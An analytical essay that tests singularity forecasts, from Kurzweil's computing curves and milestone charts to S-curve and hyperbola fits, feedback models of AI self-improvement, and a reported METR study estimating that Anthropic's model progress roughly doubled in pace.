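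Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based the date 2045 on the falling price of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times $1,000.
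3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at step 5 because he thought that matching humanity's brains in the early 2030s would not expand intelligence enough to count. AI Impacts finds no reason in the argument for choosing a billion, and suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of brains, and it leaves out software. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year,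 but he did not work out whether it would be ready as soon as the hardware. Language models have since advanced by methods other than studying the brain.

The hardware forecast comes from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book, gives it as

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This is his double exponential. *S* comes to about 2.5 billion in 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's figure for one brain, around 2023 and 10²⁶ around 2049. In 2045 it is still about 40 times too low, so his best-known date is a few years early by his own formula.

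His estimate of human brainpower has little effect on the date. The figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for reproducing what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron would take about 10¹⁹, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second per connection, and 10³ calculations per signal. Using this thousandfold higher figure delays the date for one brain by less than nine years and the date for all brains by about six.

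The choice of curve matters more. The three curves in the table start from the same value in 2000.

| Curve after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys all brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 |
| Exponential, doubling every 14.5 months | 2026 | 2066 |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 2044 | 2110 |

The middle row keeps the doubling time that Kurzweil's curve had in 2000. His own curve reaches the capacity of all human brains 17 years sooner only because its doubling time keeps shrinking. The choice of threshold changes the date even more. If spending is $10¹² a year, his formula predicts that each year's new computers will match the capacity of all human brains around 2026 and reach a billion times that capacity around 2049.

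Kurzweil also considered formulas in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if knowledge *W* grows at a rate proportional to W^a, with *a* even slightly above 1. If the rate is instead proportional to W × ln W, growth is double exponential and *W* stays finite. He preferred the logarithmic version because it matched his data and because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy. His theoretical reason for the logarithm was that a network's value to each user grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. Whether the equation produces a mathematical singularity can therefore depend on one factor, and a few decades of noisy data may not be enough to determine which factor is right.

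### The chart of historical milestones

The book's other well-known evidence is a chart of milestones, from the first life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards zero.

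The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Selection matters because it can produce a trend by itself. Suppose someone lists one event from each tenfold stretch of the past: 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so plotting gap against age on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The line would appear whatever had happened in history, as long as the person gave each stretch equal attention.

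Kurzweil's book had already responded to the charge of selection. A second chart used 15 lists of milestones that other people had compiled and showed much the same trend. Modis, who had collected these lists for his own research, acknowledges their weaknesses. Only 12 of the 15 were independent. One had come without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

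Modis sorted the 302 entries into 28 clusters and gave each a date. Until the mid-twentieth century, each milestone is on average 2.1 times as old as the next, or about three milestones for every tenfold stretch of time, as in the example above. The 15 lists show that the trend does not depend on Kurzweil's personal choices, but they can't rule out that it comes from a habit all the compilers share. In 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the intervals between notable events in 40,000 years of human history seemed to be converging to zero within a few decades, and asked whether this came from the way people allocate memory to the past. Modis makes the same point with an anecdote about someone who told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anybody would have heard of it in a thousand years.

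Kelly went further and argued that anyone who had drawn the chart in 1800 would have found a singularity due in 1800. Modis's dates allow a rough check. The gaps between his milestones shrink by about half each time, and if they keep halving, all future gaps will add up to the length of the most recent one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1). The table shows when the gaps would reach zero for someone who knew only the milestones up to a given point.

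| Last milestone known | Approximate date | Gap before it | Gaps reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 316 years | 2093 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 123 years | 2023 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 50 years | 2000 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 45 years | 2040 |

On this list, an observer in 1800 would have expected the singularity almost 300 years later, so Kelly's claim is too strong. But Modis's sources chose their events two centuries afterwards, and an observer in 1800 would probably have included more from the eighteenth century. A more serious problem is that the date in the table moves by decades with each new milestone. Shifting the endpoint by 50 years makes no visible difference to the fit of events from millions of years ago, so the date depends on the last few entries.

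Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the same 28 milestones. He assumed they were all equally important and defined the change each one brought as inversely proportional to the time until the next. The exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by one every six days in 2022 and infinite change within a year. The logistic curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. It fitted slightly better, though Modis admitted that this was a weak argument for it.

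The later years provide a better test. Modis returned to the forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and found that none of the exponential's first three milestones had appeared. A supporter of the exponential could propose the smartphone or the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 as milestones. The method has no rule for deciding whether these count, but the infinite change forecast for 2023 did not occur.

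### Pedersen's hyperbola

In 2026 Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and arrived at a date precise to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034. The tone is mocking throughout, but the method is explicit enough to examine. Each series gets a hyperbola with an added constant, *c*:

y = k / (t_s − t) + c

For each series, Pedersen tried many values of t_s, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. If the data bend towards infinity, the fit is best at some finite date and worse on either side. If they lie on a straight line, the fit keeps improving as t_s moves further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant t_s is almost straight.

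Only one series had a best date. It counted the papers about "emergent" behaviour posted over the previous 12 months on arXiv, an online archive. Without it, the date moves to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series leaves the date unchanged. A reader found that three of the exam scores in the data were wrong, but the date did not change by even a millisecond when Pedersen corrected them.

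The other four series provide little evidence about a singularity. Scores on the exam MMLU can't exceed 100%, so they can't follow a hyperbola for long. The share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot has only two data points, and a hyperbola can pass exactly through both whatever date is chosen for the singularity. The intervals between major model releases fit a straight line, and so does the number of tokens a dollar buys after Pedersen takes its logarithm. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so his conclusion that machines are improving at a constant rate holds for the token series only if the rate is a percentage.

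Pedersen infers that human excitement about AI is accelerating but that the machines themselves are not. His data don't establish even the first claim, because he compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. Exponential growth also bends upwards, and a hyperbola can fit it closely. For example, a quantity that doubles every year might have values of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The hyperbola 12/(4 − t) − 2 passes through all three points and goes to infinity in year 4, when the real value is 16. A year later, the latest three values are 2, 4 and 8, and the hyperbola that fits them goes to infinity in year 5, so the predicted singularity is still two years away, as it will be after every later refit. A finite date from a hyperbola is therefore evidence of something unusual only if an exponential fits the same data worse.

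### When AI becomes the engineer

A hyperbola is easier to defend if some mechanism would produce it. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, proposed one. Let *A* be the level of AI and *I* the intelligence of a human engineer. While people do the engineering, AI improves at the rate

dA/dt = kIA

which is exponential growth, since *I* is constant. Once *A* reaches *I*, AI takes over the engineering and the equation becomes

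dA/dt = kA²

which is hyperbolic. Kendiukhov used processor speed to stand for the level of AI, with a doubling every 18 months. He took the human brain to be 100 times as powerful as the best supercomputers, based on a median estimate of 10¹⁹ operations per second for the brain and 10¹⁷ for the machines. At that rate, AI needs about ten years to catch up with people and another 2.2 years to reach infinity. Counting from 2019, that gives a singularity around 2030 or 2031.

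Each tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about five years. The published estimates Kendiukhov cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. The highest gives a date of about 2061. The lowest implies that supercomputers overtook people in the early 2000s and that the singularity followed two years later. That did not happen, so either that estimate is far too low or fast hardware alone does not make a computer a good engineer. Kendiukhov accepts that equal computing power would not guarantee equal intelligence.

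The date depends even more on how strongly AI's level affects its rate of improvement. In the general version of the model, dA/dt is proportional to A^n after the takeover, which comes in about 2029. If growth continues smoothly through the takeover, the last phase lasts 1/(0.462 × (n − 1)) years.

| n | Length of the last phase | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 years | 2031 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 years | 2033 |
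| 1.1 | 22 years | 2051 |
| 1.01 | 216 years | 2245 |
| 1 | endless | never |

The history of processor speeds can't be used to determine *n*, because people were doing the engineering throughout. If the feedback is only logarithmic, the model produces Kurzweil's double exponential and never reaches infinity.

Kendiukhov also added random noise to the model. With one set of values, the model without noise reaches infinity after 25 periods. In simulations with noise, it did so after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in some runs it had not done so after 200. Noise can also make a hyperbolic curve look exponential, so a process whose data look exponential may still be hyperbolic. Kendiukhov treats 2030 as the earliest date at which his assumptions would allow a singularity. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes the model more a way of exploring assumptions than a forecast.

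### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Modis's central objection applies to every formula that rises without limit. He argues that natural growth follows S-curves, and that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The table shows how slowly the difference between the two curves becomes visible.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | How far an exponential would be above the logistic |
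|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 13% | 87% | 15% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Modis considers a 15% difference enough to tell an exponential from a logistic curve. When the curves differ by that much, the quantity has reached 13% of its ceiling and can grow only another sevenfold or so. Before that point, ordinary measurement error may hide the slowdown completely. Total American oil production from 1859 to 1951 fits an exponential about as well as a logistic curve, and by 1951 it had reached about 20% of the ceiling Modis estimates.

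The same arithmetic also weakens any claim to know where the ceiling is. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since AD 0, at 50-year intervals, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by 2700. He put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way. An S-curve fitted to yearly population figures since 1900 is already flattening.

Some of his lower ceilings have been exceeded. In 2005 he estimated that internet use had reached its limit in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would level off at 33% within ten years. He expected a decade of slow growth before another S-curve might begin. But the number of users kept rising, and the ITU estimates that about three-quarters of the world's population was online in 2025. Even if everybody in the US and the EU was online, more than 70% of people elsewhere were too.

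Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, estimated a ceiling for the data that the world produces each year. He fitted curves to seven yearly figures, which rose from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012. At least the last figure was a forecast, since he was writing in 2011. An exponential curve had a correlation of 0.9997 with the data, and a logistic curve had 0.9999. The logistic curve levels off at 13,200 exabytes a year and reaches 90% of that by 2020.

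Makarenko also ran both curves backwards to find when the world would have produced one bit a year. The exponential gave 1885 and the logistic 1898. He compared these with 1883, the average date of a few early digital inventions, so this rough test favoured the exponential. He rejected the exponential anyway because it would have the world producing more bits than there are particles in the universe by 2342. That is a good reason to expect the growth to end before then, but it doesn't support 13.2 zettabytes over any other ceiling.

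A physical limit such as electricity supply might provide a firmer ceiling than a curve, but predicting when the internet will reach it requires a forecast of efficiency as well as of growth. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) argued that the internet would run out of electricity before any singularity. It assumed that stored data doubled every two years and that the internet used 2% of the world's electricity, and concluded that the internet would need 66% by 2045 and all of it by 2062. These percentages match a rise of two percentage points a year from 2013, not a doubling every two years. If electricity use had doubled along with the data, it would have reached 100% by about 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% in 2024. The share stayed low because equipment had become far more efficient.

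### The reply from successive S-curves

Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. Whether this sustains growth depends on how high the successors' ceilings are and when they arrive. If a new technology arrives every ten years with ten times the ceiling of the one before, the total grows by an average of 26% a year indefinitely, with slower and faster stretches. If each new technology adds the same amount as the last, the total rises in a straight line. For the percentage growth rate to rise, successors must arrive at ever shorter intervals or raise the ceiling by a larger factor each time.

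Successors do sometimes appear, as in American oil production. Annual output peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, but fracking raised it past the old peak in 2018.

Modis replies that the small S-curves together form a larger one, which also has a ceiling. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter again towards the end. He therefore takes shortening technology cycles as a sign of exhaustion, rather than of acceleration as Kurzweil does. But Modis's model is symmetrical, so cycles 30% as long as the longest occur both when the large curve is 13% complete and when it is 87% complete. Cycle length therefore can't show which half of the large curve a technology is in unless the long middle cycles have already passed. Modis thought they had for Microsoft Windows, because Windows XP had lasted longest and the next two versions lasted only a little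 over half as long. He expected the process to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than XP.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive curves to AI. They modelled the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 as the sum of three logistic curves.

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added by the end |
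|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

By this model, the number of new systems per year peaks around 2024, and the third wave is about 97% complete by 2040. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future unless new theory starts another wave. The end date is 2037 for systems from academic developers and 2033 for those from industrial ones.

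The count gives a small improvement and a major breakthrough the same weight, so it can level off while AI's abilities keep growing. The method also can't predict a new wave. A forecaster who had fitted only the first two waves would have expected the total to stop near 79 systems, but the third wave is 21 times as large as those two combined. This history supports Kurzweil's reply more than the prediction of a plateau, though three waves are too few to establish a pattern.

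The most pessimistic fit to METR's time horizons depends on a similar assumption. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) separates the gains from base models and from reasoning and fits an S-curve to each. In this fit, the base curve passed its midpoint just after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The reasoning curve would pass its midpoint soon after the paper's publication, leading to a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential keeps rising. The paper finds that S-curves fit better than the alternatives it tried within its own model, but warns that its fit and METR's are not directly comparable. The plateau also requires that no third source of improvement appears. Three months after the paper, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was three times the horizon of Opus 4.5. This shows no plateau yet, though one lower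 bound can't refute the forecast.

Three kinds of evidence would strengthen the case for successive S-curves. The overall doubling time should stay constant or shrink through past changes of technology, as it did in Kurzweil's data on computing. The next technology should already be in use and growing quickly while the old one slows. There should also be an independent reason, from physics or cost, to think the new technology's ceiling is much higher. Internet traffic does not meet the first condition, because its doubling time has lengthened since 2000. Language models have met it so far, but only through one change, from larger base models to training in reasoning.

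### Tests for a fitted date

A forecaster who derives a date from a curve should first compare it with serious alternatives. A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Jin and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which includes such a penalty and gives better models lower scores. Their sum of three logistic curves scored 168.6, a single logistic 371 and an exponential 444. The log-periodic power law, a formula from research on financial bubbles that, like a hyperbola, breaks down at a finite date, scored 168.9. Statisticians usually regard a difference of less than 2 as too small to decide between models, so by the AIC, a curve that levels off and one that breaks down at a finite date describe the history of AI systems about equally well. The sum of logistics did have a much lower average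 percentage error, 3% against 15%, but that measure gives more weight to the small early counts.

The second requirement is to fit the curve to only the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's results with several new models and compares how well each one fits the data used to build it. Such a comparison can expose a bad model, but a flexible formula may fit past data closely and still predict badly.

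Later data fit the exponential curve Makarenko rejected better than his logistic curve. For 2020, the exponential gives 63.7 zettabytes and the logistic gives 11.9. The market research firm IDC estimated that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes that year. The close match must be partly luck, since such estimates are rough. IDC also expected growth of only 23% a year from 2020 to 2025, about half the exponential's rate. At that rate, the exponential would be far too high by 2025.

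A forecast date needs a range that covers uncertainty in both the data and the curve. For example, METR's figures from January 2026 can be used to estimate when a model will have a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours, about five doublings short. A model would reach 167 hours in February 2027 at METR's doubling time since 2024 (89 days), or in July 2028 at the doubling time since 2019 (196 days). METR put Opus 4.5's horizon between 2.8 and 12.2 hours, and including that uncertainty widens the range to between October 2026 and January 2029. All these dates assume exponential growth. If growth follows an S-curve with a low enough ceiling, no model will reach a one-month horizon.

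## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A curve fitted to past data can show that the growth rate has changed, but whether the rate will keep rising depends on what drives it. A faster modem does little to help engineers design the next one. AI may be different, because AI research consists largely of programming, planning experiments and interpreting results, and AI systems can now do part of that work. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, and Good's intelligence explosion is its extreme case.

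### When feedback leads to a singularity

Let *A* be the capability of the best AI and *R* the amount of research effort. A common way to describe progress is

dA/dt = c·A^φ·R

where *c* is a constant and φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help, for instance by providing better tools. If it is negative, they hinder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this kind in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly level while the number of scientists rose severalfold.

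As long as people do the research, *R* does not depend on *A*. If φ is below 1 and *R* grows at a constant percentage rate, capability also eventually grows exponentially. A long, steady trend such as Moore's law therefore doesn't require machines that do research.

Now suppose AI does the research, and effort rises with capability as A^λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling capability doubles research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling capability adds only 41%. Putting this into the first equation gives

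dA/dt = c·A^(φ+λ)

Kendiukhov's model has the same form, with a single exponent *n* in place of φ + λ. Splitting the exponent helps because one part describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the other describes how much improvements in AI contribute to research.

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises. If the sum is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the rate rises with capability and growth is hyperbolic. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

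| φ + λ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | infinite after 41 months |

Feedback exists in all three rows, since better AI adds to research effort in each, but it is strong enough to produce a singularity only in the last. The sum may also change over time. λ could be small while AI does only a few research tasks, rise as AI takes over more of them, and fall again once something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits research.

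### METR's study of Anthropic

AI companies hold the best evidence about this feedback, because they have unreleased models and records of how their staff use them. On 5 November 2026 METR published its study of one such company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

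In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could examine. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used computing power, the amount of computing power used for training, headcount, code output, and staff surveys on how much AI helped. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

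The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AECI is roughly logarithmic, as the ECI is, the percentage growth rate of capability has nearly doubled.

Unreleased models contribute to this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, so much of the result depends on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

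The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

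Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed about the evidence. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks. METR also noted that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster.

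METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most ordinary explanation, did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting people, and there are few signs so far of AI carrying out research entirely by itself.

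Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) has since concluded from the public report that the company has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

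### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover much of METR's reasoning about AI's share of the acceleration and about possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

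Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, but accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

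KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration then under way. The public report put AI's effect on research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and contained data from which METR calculated 1.97. The numerical difference is trivial, but Anthropic's threshold is also set at two.

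METR has disputed Anthropic's claims before. Its May 2026 review found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Future work may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement from October 2026, under which six METR employees can publish assessments without prior approval and with only limited redactions. For the November study, outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but not most of the evidence offered for its cause.

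### How much faster researchers would have to work

Researchers would have to speed up much more than overall progress does, because they supply only one of its inputs. In Cotra's calculation, AI capability grows through both better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

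Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. She gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research moves faster.

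The tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement with the tenfold figure striking. But according to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not necessarily speed up the whole company.

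Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already given reasons for doubt. If a fourfold gain applied to all of a researcher's work, Anthropic would have to value AI assistance as highly as having its technical staff do four hours of everything, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author considered this very unlikely. People asked how much faster they complete the tasks they give to AI could easily report a higher number, since they tend to give it the tasks it does well.

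Code output is a firmer but narrower measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. When code takes less effort to produce, people are also more likely to write programs they would once have done without. The eightfold increase is therefore compatible with anything from a modest gain in research to a very large one.

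Cotra's calculation implies that if AI doubled the pace of progress, researchers must have become roughly ten times as productive. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible has a reason to think that the pace rose by less than METR estimates, or that something besides AI caused more of the rise.

### Other explanations for the break

The spread of reasoning models is one possible explanation for faster AI progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's study by comparing the ECI scores of individual companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have seen the same gain from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

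If so, each company had a single speed-up, and AI agents need not have caused either. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to agents, because the agents of that time were too weak. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against one version of this explanation, that Anthropic began increasing its training spending faster. It does not rule out that Anthropic got better at using reinforcement learning.

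METR partly accepts this explanation. It says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration a year later. For both to be true, AI's contribution must have grown as the other causes faded, keeping the pace roughly the same. That could have happened, but much of METR's evidence for it is redacted.

The shape of the data is ambiguous too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart in several ways. A sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version still includes an acceleration, but a smaller one. A jump from a larger model raises capability once and is not evidence of how quickly later models will improve.

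In September 2026, before METR's study appeared, Naam argued that the rate of AI progress had not kept climbing. On the ECI, the industry's best released models have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which supports him. METR's result is consistent with this, because Anthropic could have sped up while catching up with OpenAI without making the overall frontier move faster. But Naam could not have seen the unreleased models. If they are as good as METR's data indicate, the public record will show a steeper rise once companies release models that good.

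### Why one doubling of pace is not enough

Even if AI did double the pace, the pace might not rise again. Suppose people do the research, their total effort grows by 50% a year, φ is below 1, and progress has settled at a steady rate. New AI tools then double everybody's output, once, and never improve further. In the first equation above, progress immediately becomes twice as fast and then slows:

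| Years after the tools arrive | Pace, compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the old growth in effort can no longer sustain the new pace. These figures are the same for any φ below 1. Over the first year, the pace averages 1.7 times the old one, which is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of benchmark scores is therefore not enough to distinguish a single improvement in tools from the start of runaway growth.

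To keep the pace at 2, research effort would have to grow by 125% a year instead of 50%. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, arguing that its human workforce can't grow that quickly for long, so AI must supply an ever larger boost just to hold progress at the new rate. That boost has probably been growing, since the models have improved, but it can still be too small to raise the pace further.

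One test from the feedback model is whether the pace keeps rising as capability rises, as it should if φ + λ is above 1. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 AECI points a year. If feedback were strong enough to double the pace every 29 points, the next 29 would take just under nine months instead of 12. That three-month difference is about the usual gap between major models, so one more year of scores might not settle the question either. Two or three further doublings of the pace would, because the later ones would take only a few months each.

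METR says it might have underestimated the acceleration because there were signs that some growth rates had risen further by the end of its study. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence considerably by publishing the pace for each quarter, AI's estimated share of it, and how both changed as the models improved.

### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

The best-known argument that research slows as it advances predates language models. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not bring about a singularity without much better software. They thought that writing software with human-level intelligence would first require a deep scientific understanding of the human mind.

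Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually find they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The brain is an extreme case, with structures that evolution has shaped for particular purposes over millions of years. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

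Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes once repeated passages are compressed. Most of the brain's complexity would then come from repeating and adapting a limited number of patterns. He also disputed that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold gain, faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

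Kurzweil's example shows that software can improve as quickly as hardware, but it concerns a single problem and leaves out how much more effort the later gains required. His argument about the genome is also incomplete, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand and a brain needs years of experience before it can do much.

Language models have undermined Allen and Greaves' main premise more than Kurzweil's reply did, because companies built them without first explaining human thought. But the complexity brake could still exist, because AI research could get harder with each advance for reasons unrelated to the brain. In the feedback model, the brake is a low or negative φ. METR's study weakens the claim that the brake is already strong at Anthropic, where METR saw no sharply diminishing returns. However, some of the evidence for that conclusion is redacted, and a brake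 could also appear later.

### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the objection more fully in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and he argues that its defenders have not given enough evidence for such an unusual pattern.

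His first main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results in several fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

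These figures show diminishing returns, but not by themselves that returns diminish too fast for a singularity. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the feedback model, steady growth with those inputs implies a φ of about 0.8. A technology with the same φ would need a λ just over 0.2 for hyperbolic growth, so each doubling of capability would have to raise research effort by about 15%. That isn't a demanding requirement if the technology can do its own research.

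Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy is much less favourable, corresponding to a φ of about −2. Each doubling of productivity would then have to multiply research effort more than eightfold, which seems out of reach. AI research could lie near either case. Its φ is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a doubling of capability, and because the field was most productive in the same years that companies hired fastest and bought the most computing power.

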